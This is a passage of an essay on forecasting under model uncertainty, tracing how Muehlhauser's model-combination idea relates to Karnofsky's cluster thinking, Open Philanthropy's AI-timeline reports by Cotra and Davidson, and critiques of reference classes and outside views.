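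Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, borrowed less from Muehlhauser. Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, advises people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He suggests that the result could serve as one model in a larger combination. He thanks Muehlhauser for feedback but traces many of his ideas to Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. His test for adjustments is stricter than Muehlhauser's advice to be "very careful". Someone with unusual information may depart from the common view if trustworthy people would accept the departure after seeing that information, and Beckstead recommends actually trying to convince such people. By this test, Yudkowsky's confidence about free will would need support from people outside his own circle.

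### Karnofsky's cluster thinking

Muehlhauser's post credits Karnofsky's advice to investigate things from "many different angles" and the "many weak arguments" idea of Jonah Sinick, another former GiveWell employee. Sinick's idea has also met objections. A year later, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky claims no originality and lists Muehlhauser's post among the ideas that overlap with his.

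In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against each other. The person gives very uncertain perspectives little weight, however extreme their conclusions. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust if its conclusion would probably stay the same after more information and thought.

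His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates for uncertainty. He halves the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. He cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in succession, which leaves one part in 8,000. Space research still wins if its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and estimates about the distant future can easily be that much higher. The cluster thinker counts this calculation as one weak point in favor of space research, but chooses vaccination because expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the record of similar charities all favor it.

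Karnofsky mainly argues that a single bad estimate can ruin a chain of estimates. Hanson had broken the case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) into ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should be 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked an unlikely condition, the conclusion fails completely. Karnofsky also cites Nate Silver and Tetlock's foxes, as Muehlhauser had.

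Cluster thinking differs from Muehlhauser's method in two ways that matter for AI. First, it is a way to choose actions, and Karnofsky says someone can use it to reach a decision without forming a view of how likely space colonization is, so it is not a complete forecasting method. Second, it treats the inside view, a detailed causal argument, as one perspective among others, while Muehlhauser uses it to make a final adjustment. The less robust the argument is, the less it can change the result, which would have limited the influence of confident arguments on either side of the dispute about an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky did not want people to abandon sequence thinking, however. He considered it better for discussion and for finding new ideas, and thought the world probably needed more of it.

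### A worked example with three models

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tries to express this mathematically and calls the step of combining the models "model combination and adjustment". Each model *i* gives an expected value *eᵢ* for an action. Because the model has flaws, a better version would give a different answer, and *uᵢ* is the standard deviation of the answers that version might give. If these uncertainties are independent and normally distributed, each model's weight is proportional to 1/*uᵢ²*, as in Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's rule for combining estimates. Here, though, *uᵢ* measures the forecaster's own doubt about each model, which can't be obtained from a data set.

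Jacob Steinhardt also did the calculations for the companion page, *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*. Alice is deciding whether to put $1,000 into her friend Bob's plan for a new smartphone operating system, and she has three ways to estimate what the investment will be worth in five years:

- She guesses that Bob has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a company worth $20 billion. This makes her stake worth $20,000, but she has almost no idea of the true chance, and her range runs from $20 to $20 million.
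- Investors like her have earned about 1.3 times their money over three and a half years, which implies $1,454. Her range is roughly $145 to $14,500.
- Two friends who know the plan advise against it or expect a loss, which suggests $500, with a range of $50 to $5,000.

A plain average of the three estimates is about $7,300. Steinhardt instead multiplied the three probability densities at each possible value, took the cube root and rescaled the result. A value then counts as likely only if no model gives it a very low probability. The first model hardly affects the outcome because it spreads its probability over such a wide range.

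| Alice's first model | Median of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| $20,000, very uncertain | $960 |
| 10⁵⁰ dollars, far more uncertain still | $896 |
| 80% sure of at least $10,000 | $6,569 |

Making the first model far more optimistic but also more uncertain slightly lowers the combined forecast, while making it more reliable raises the forecast almost sevenfold. Averaging the three distributions, the other method described earlier, would have kept a third of the first model's upside. Muehlhauser does not choose between these methods in his post, although the choice can affect the forecast more than the weights do.

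The $960 is a median, and an investor who cares about average returns needs the mean, so the figure does not prove that Alice should refuse. Karnofsky added a note in July 2014 saying that his distributions had such long tails that their means were unrealistically high, though he thought the same general points applied to means. In October he added that the formula assumes uncorrelated models. The method also requires Alice to judge how wrong each model might be instead of how relevant it is, and for an unprecedented event she would still be guessing.

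### Later forecasts at Open Philanthropy

GiveWell's research arm became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to a note in GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, and is now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser moved there from MIRI, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes him as a senior research analyst. The organization forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which it defined as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser helped spell out this definition, which includes the comparison Hanson preferred, whatever weight that comparison had in the forecasts.

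In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the kind of model that the reader with the three-quarters weight had lacked. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains her six hypotheses about the amount. One used the computation that evolution has performed since the first neurons, another used what a human brain performs while growing up, and a third started from the genome. The other three combined the brain's processing power with different assumptions about how much data a system needs to tell whether a change has improved it.

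The six hypotheses gave very different answers. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, the growing-up hypothesis required about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, while the last three required about 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷. Cotra gave the growing-up hypothesis a weight of 5% and all six together 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. Her median date was 2052.

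Cotra's method is closer to Bayesian model averaging than to the combination that Muehlhauser recommended, because her six hypotheses are rival answers to one question. They also share assumptions about hardware prices, spending and better algorithms. If algorithms improved faster than she assumed, all six would give dates that are too late, and reweighting them would not correct this.

In *AMA*, an online question session, Cotra (2021) was unusually open about how she set the weights. She gave more weight to the hypotheses that needed less data after readers of a draft told her she was giving them too little. She distinguished disagreements about facts or a model's structure, which people can often settle, from disagreements about how much weight to give each consideration. In her experience, most large, lasting disagreements about AI timelines were about weight, and they depended on each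 person's "hard-to-access mental alchemy". Daniel Kokotajlo, who admired her report, had a median of about 2032, and she thought most of his disagreement with her was about weight. Combining models had made it easier to see where they disagreed, but it had not brought their views much closer.

In the same session, a participant called iarwain linked to Muehlhauser's post and asked Cotra how she chose the best reference classes. Cotra said that she had no "satisfying general answer" and in practice started with whichever approaches she could make progress on. This exchange is the only visible connection between the post and her work. It took place months after she had circulated her report, so it cannot show that the post influenced the report.

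She also described two conflicting outside views. The future is hard to predict, which suggests spreading probability widely, including over the next few years. But people who predict that something extraordinary will happen very soon have a bad record. Iarwain proposed combining the two into a wide forecast that leans towards later dates. Cotra agreed that this was fair and said she often made her forecasts wider than felt reasonable. At the time, she gave a 12–15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2055.

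Tom Davidson, a colleague, started from past achievements instead. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked when someone would build AGI, given that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, he treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession puts that chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. This implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and, after 65 failures, still gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Setting the first-year chance at 1 in 300, as an illustration, lowers the 2036 figure to about 4%. The result therefore depends heavily on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose using common sense and reference classes.

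Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* names two of these classes, ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures. Davidson then adjusted the result for the growing number of researchers and amount of computation. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. For 2100, his *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

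Davidson's forecast comes closer to Muehlhauser's two steps than any other at Open Philanthropy. But the idea of correcting a forecast in stages goes back at least to Kahneman and Tversky, so the resemblance is little evidence that Davidson got it from Muehlhauser. In early 2023, the research group Epoch AI went a step further and gave its own subjective weights to whole forecasting approaches. Longterm Wiki reports that the inside-view models had a median of around 2052, while the outside-view models had a median later than 2100.

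Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both predate ChatGPT. In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy's AI timelines had been bad, and asked readers to contradict him if he was wrong. His post appears in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about ajeya cotra*. Cotra has since moved to METR, which evaluates AI systems, and placed third among 413 participants in a contest to forecast AI developments. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her afterwards, reports that she sees a meaningful chance of as much change in the next 23 years as in the last 10,000.

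## What do critics object to, and what are the replies?

Cotra and Davidson had to use judgement to choose and weight the components of their forecasts, and most criticism of Muehlhauser's method concerns judgements of this kind. Some critics were readers of his post. Others criticised the wider practice of using and combining outside views, so their objections apply to the post only where it recommends that practice.

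### Choosing the reference classes

In the comments under *Model Combination and Adjustment*, one reader asked whether combining many outside views amounts to taking an inside view. To decide that the arrival of farming resembles the arrival of AI, a forecaster already needs some idea of how both work. Another reader agreed, but added that picking one favorite outside view because it gives the right answer has the same effect. That reply defends Muehlhauser against people who use one reference class, but it concedes that combining outside views also relies on an inside view.

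A third reader thought the objection held only if forecasters could choose their outside views freely. If they first settled how to select them, for instance by fixing how to pick ten experts, and only then formulated the question, the combined forecast should be free of that arbitrariness. This would certainly stop people from dropping a reference class once they saw what it implied. But a list made before the question is known suits recurring questions, such as those about elections or product sales. It may contain nothing relevant to unprecedented events, which Muehlhauser's post was written for.

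One reader in the same thread weakened the objection by pointing out that every inside view is an analogy too. Someone who expects the thing in their pocket to be their wallet, because it was their wallet five seconds ago, is relying on a similarity between two moments. The reader suggested that the distinction between inside and outside views might be a distraction, and that people should instead work out how far to trust each model. Muehlhauser's method could still work without the distinction, since combining models helps whenever their errors differ. But a forecaster could no longer present the combined outside views as an independent check on their own theories.

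### Setting the weights

David Manheim's examples in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) show the difficulty better than the restaurant example does. When Tesla's shares cost $1,800, he asked what they would cost six months later. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for about 90% of the previous year, but that range was plainly no guide. All stocks, or all car makers, would be worse guides. Few shares had risen ninefold in a year, and those that had were not much like Tesla.

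He also asked how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un would live. Male life expectancy in North Korea was 68. Kim's brother had died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a better comparison, and dictators of small nuclear powers better still, especially those who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program. Each narrower class is more similar to Kim's case but has fewer members, and the last contains only Kim.

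Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can limit the problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

Manheim recommended consulting several models. One reader replied that this was nicely written but did not solve the problem of how to choose a reference class, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve it by the end of 2021. The reader had already raised the problem in *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, with the example of a friend, Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Any of these facts could define a reference class, so a forecaster can nearly always find one that gives the desired answer.

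Another commenter treated this as a problem of weighting models by their relevance and simplicity, and perhaps by whether their biases offset one another. But *N* stocks can form 2ᴺ groups, which is over a million for only 20 stocks, even before anyone chooses a time period. Nobody can assign sensible prior weights to that many groups. The commenter advised forecasters to remember that past experience determines which reference classes come to mind, and to widen their uncertainty accordingly. How much to widen it depends on their guess at how many other classes they could have considered.

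Overlap between classes makes this worse. In the earlier invented example, the history of economic transitions gave a 90% chance of a new growth mode and the history of failed prophecies gave 0%, so the combined forecast with equal weights is 45%. If somebody splits the prophecies into religious, political and technological ones and weights all four classes equally, the forecast falls to 22.5% without any new evidence. Equal weights, which Armstrong recommends when there is no strong evidence for unequal ones, therefore protect a forecaster only if the list of classes is reasonable.

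Manheim answered that weights were better than nothing but not the right solution, because a forecaster first needs a causal model of the thing being forecast. If share prices move like a random walk, last year's price range hardly matters. The forecast depends on how much the price tends to move, and options prices show how much movement traders expect. The useful reference class is then the past gap between expected and actual movement, for Tesla and similar shares, and exactly which shares are included matters much less. Manheim had tested something like this in a forecasting tournament, in effect making small adjustments to one very good model. He took his probabilities from options prices, occasionally changed them slightly to allow for things like stock splits, and scored far better than some competitors who built their own models from historical prices.

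Few unprecedented events have an options market, though, and Manheim considered the lifespans of dictators a fundamentally hard question. He also warned that adding a little complexity with a causal model could improve the central estimate slightly but make the estimate of uncertainty far worse. People forecasting COVID deaths often began with a crude trend and sensibly wide error bars. Then they built an epidemic model and ran it 100 times with different infection rates, which gave them a narrow range that they were reluctant to widen. The model's assumptions failed when schools reopened or people became more cautious.

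This objection applies to the post, which gives no rule for setting weights, but the method can still be useful. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments also had an endless choice of reference classes, and many did well, so forecasters seem able to handle the problem by judgement for political questions that have an answer within a year or so.

### Averaging histories that are all true

Yudkowsky made a deeper objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published in April 2013, three months before the post. He was criticizing people who rely on one historical comparison, but his argument also counts against averaging several.

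He lists processes that grew in very different ways. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books written in Europe rose faster than exponentially. He shares the cynical view that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment has produced roughly constant yearly progress. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a complex new mechanism in a day. He says these cases are "all simultaneously true" rather than competing claims about a single law of growth, and that each describes what happens with a different kind of investment in intelligence. A forecaster should therefore look for a causal model that would have produced all of them.

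As a simpler case, suppose a car uses eight liters of fuel per 100 km in town and five on the motorway. Both figures are correct, but their average is a poor forecast for a motorway trip. For a mountain road, a driver would do better to work out how speed, weight and slope affect fuel use.

Yudkowsky supports his argument with the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but the observations came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers began to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should model what drives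 people's behavior, such as their preferences and the available technology, because a pattern observed under the old policy may not last.

Yudkowsky thinks Moore's Law is a pattern of this kind. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since the trend depends on how fast engineers can solve problems of a given difficulty.

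He works through an equally naive extrapolation in the other direction. Suppose researchers who work at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In continuous form, if *s* is the time the researchers experience and computers run at speed *eˢ*, then d*s*/d*t* = *eˢ*. The solution is *s* = −ln(*c* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *c*.

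Yudkowsky did not believe this numerical forecast, and acknowledged that physical limits would intervene. He concluded only that the trend should bend upwards. Someone who disagrees could say that chips get harder to design as fast as the researchers improve. Yudkowsky replies that human engineers working at constant speed should then have progressed more slowly than they did, unless the difficulty happens to jump just when AIs take over the research. Past data can therefore count against a causal model, which is why he prefers arguing about causes to arguing about reference classes.

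He has an imaginary critic give the obvious reply, that people can count the transistors on a chip but nobody can measure "difficulty" or "knowledge". Hanson made a related point about his own work after reading a draft. He wrote that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible, and that models nearly always leave out something important. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that a lot can go wrong with them, but he denied that this makes reference classes a good solution.

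A commenter under *Multitudinous outside views* found this part of Yudkowsky's paper frustrating, because many weak outside views are plausibly much better than the single brittle one he attacked. That answers Yudkowsky's complaint about overconfidence, but not the point that the histories concern different things. Muehlhauser partly answers that point by saying that outside views work best when the causal structures are similar. A forecaster who follows him should give less weight to an old hardware trend once machines do the research. But a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If AI would speed up growth more than anything in the historical record, as Yudkowsky expected, only the adjustment step could raise the forecast that far.

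### Collecting weak arguments for a favored side

Jonah Sinick's "many weak arguments", which Muehlhauser cites as a form of model combination, raised a different worry. Sinick had been a mathematician who looked for one strong argument on each question, but his opinions kept changing as new evidence came in. He came to think that several independent weak arguments were more reliable. He gave six reasons to think that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings, each with a decent counterargument. If the counterarguments were independent and each had a 50% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed only about 1.6% of the time. Sinick allowed for some dependence and was about 90% confident in the conclusion.

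One critic replied that motivated reasoning is a greater danger with weak arguments, because anyone can find a few weak arguments for the side they favor, but wanting a conclusion to be true does not make it easier to prove. People also hear more arguments for whatever their friends believe, and arguments that look separate often rest on the same method or assumption.

Sinick accepted that these were real weaknesses but thought them smaller than they looked. He had meant people to list weak arguments both for and against a claim, ask opponents for theirs when the stakes are high, and use strong arguments as well. Four to eight arguments would often be enough. As a safeguard, he suggested asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, deriving several independent predictions, and checking them. He had expected people to find more and better arguments for a true claim than for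 its opposite. Another commenter doubted this, because the arguments people find depend heavily on what they already believe.

The independence assumption matters most here, as it does when combining forecasts. If there is even a 10% chance that one shared mistake undermines all six of Sinick's arguments, the chance that they all fail rises from 1.6% to over 11%. In Sinick's own example of such a mistake, an investor sees that a sector is growing, that colleagues like it, that the business looks sound and that impressive people are joining it, but all four signs come from the same bubble.

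This criticism applies less to Muehlhauser's post than to Sinick's version, because a reference class with a recorded frequency is harder to distort than a loose argument. But forecasters who use Muehlhauser's method still choose their own classes. The most practical protection is probably to seek out the classes an opponent would use, as Wei Dai did when he asked MIRI's supporters for theirs.

### What counts as an outside view?

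Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". Two years earlier, he had summarized the research on Tetlock's best forecasters and urged people to take the outside view far more often. Since then, he had heard people use "outside view" for extending a trend, trusting expert surveys, distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction, correcting for a bias by an amount that feels right, and averaging several methods with intuitive weights, which he calls *foxy aggregation*. People used "inside view" for an equally mixed set of things, and Cotra's timelines model was on both of his lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He worried that people were giving the other methods credit for experimental results achieved with reference classes.

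Kokotajlo also wrote that many people seemed to think the correct procedure was to use some outside-view methods, add inside-view methods if they felt expert enough, and take a weighted sum with weights chosen by intuition. He objected that "This is not Tetlock's advice", and that it is not the lesson of the forecasting tournaments either. He admitted to having done it himself.

Kokotajlo does not mention Muehlhauser, whose procedure is slightly different. Muehlhauser combines only outside views and brings in the inside view afterwards, which is closer to the usual advice to start from a base rate and adjust. But where no track record exists, his weights rest just as much on intuition, and his restaurant example stretches the term "outside view". Yelp reviews and Jade's opinion are other people's judgements of one restaurant, not records of how similar restaurants turned out. A commenter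 under *Model Combination and Adjustment* noticed this and thought they looked more like inside views. By Kokotajlo's lists, trusting the crowd on Yelp would usually be called an outside view and trusting Jade an inside one.

Two later reviewers on LessWrong defended the distinction. One said that remembering to take an outside view had often made their beliefs more accurate, and that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" without anyone wanting to ban them. This reviewer would only have asked people to consider saying more exactly what they mean. Kokotajlo called that suggestion "very sensible" but stood by his own. The other reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth transitions an outside view overstated how strong the reasoning was, but still found the two terms useful. This reviewer uses "outside view" for looking for patterns and "inside view" for looking for mechanisms,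 and considers neither better by definition.

Another reader suggested dropping only the word "the" and continuing to speak of "outside views", as Muehlhauser had proposed in 2013. The reader's suggestion came from a comment on an essay about democracy, and Muehlhauser's post lists an incoming link from a comment there, so his post may have directly influenced the suggestion. This milder change makes people admit that there are several outside views, but unlike Kokotajlo's more specific vocabulary, it doesn't make them say whether theirs is a count of past cases or a feeling that something sounds strange.

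### Two of the post's supporting examples

Muehlhauser supports his advice about wording by saying that gender-neutral language can reduce male bias in people's associations. The reader who doubted this had not checked the research, but reasoned that many studies of associations had failed to replicate. Muehlhauser's source, *Representation of the sexes in language* (Stahlberg, Braun and colleagues, 2007), is a review chapter in a book, so no single replication could settle the matter. But researchers have run a large test of an experiment by the same research group.

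In the original 2001 study, 90 German speakers named three celebrities in each of four fields, such as sport and politics. Those who saw the masculine plural that German traditionally uses for mixed groups named fewer women than those who saw forms that explicitly include women. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated the study in twelve labs, with 1,479 people in the closest replication. Those who saw the masculine form named 2.5 women out of 12 on average. Those who saw both forms written out named 3.6, and those who saw a spelling with a capital I in the middle (as in *DoktorInnen*) named 5.5. The overall effect was 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in the original. Two of the original researchers took part, but the team had fixed its analysis plan in advance.

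So the reader's suspicion was reasonable but probably wrong. But Muehlhauser's wording needs correcting, because the forms that named women explicitly also did better than a neutral one. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, say that the relative merits of neutral and explicit forms are still debated. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, cites many experiments that found a male bias and two that did not. An experiment on which singers come to mind is also only indirect evidence that saying "an outside view" makes forecasters less overconfident.

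The other doubtful example is the end of rising processor speeds, Muehlhauser's case of an inside view beating an outside view. One reader recalled that when IBM gave up on 4 GHz processors in 2004, it had plans for speeds up to at least 5 GHz. Muehlhauser had a researcher look into this, and the findings are in the comments under *Model Combination and Adjustment*.

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to *V*²*f*, where *V* is the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. For decades, engineers shrank transistors and lowered the voltage, which let them raise the frequency without producing more heat overall. But lowering the voltage also meant lowering the threshold at which a transistor switches on, and each 0.1-volt cut in that threshold lets about ten times as much current leak through the transistor when it is off. Around 2004 the leakage became unmanageable, so the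 voltage could no longer fall as before and higher frequencies meant more heat.

Engineers had long known about the leakage. Robert Dennard and his colleagues mentioned it in 1974, and a 1995 paper he co-wrote predicted that it would remain fairly harmless until 2004. The industry's shared roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" of problems with no known manufacturable solution, which the industry might hit between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the industry would hit it. The roadmap's editions from 2001 to 2005 kept projecting fast growth in frequency, until the 2007 edition cut the figures sharply and added heat to its list of reasons. The roadmap describes these figures as targets, not predictions, and the researcher was unsure how far that excuses them.

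The engineers' inside view was therefore very good on the mechanism and timing of the danger, but they could not tell from it whether someone would find a way around the danger. Their view was closer to Yudkowsky's weak inside view than to the confident forecast in Muehlhauser's example. The researcher had just begun asking people in the industry about the optimistic figures when Muehlhauser paused the project.
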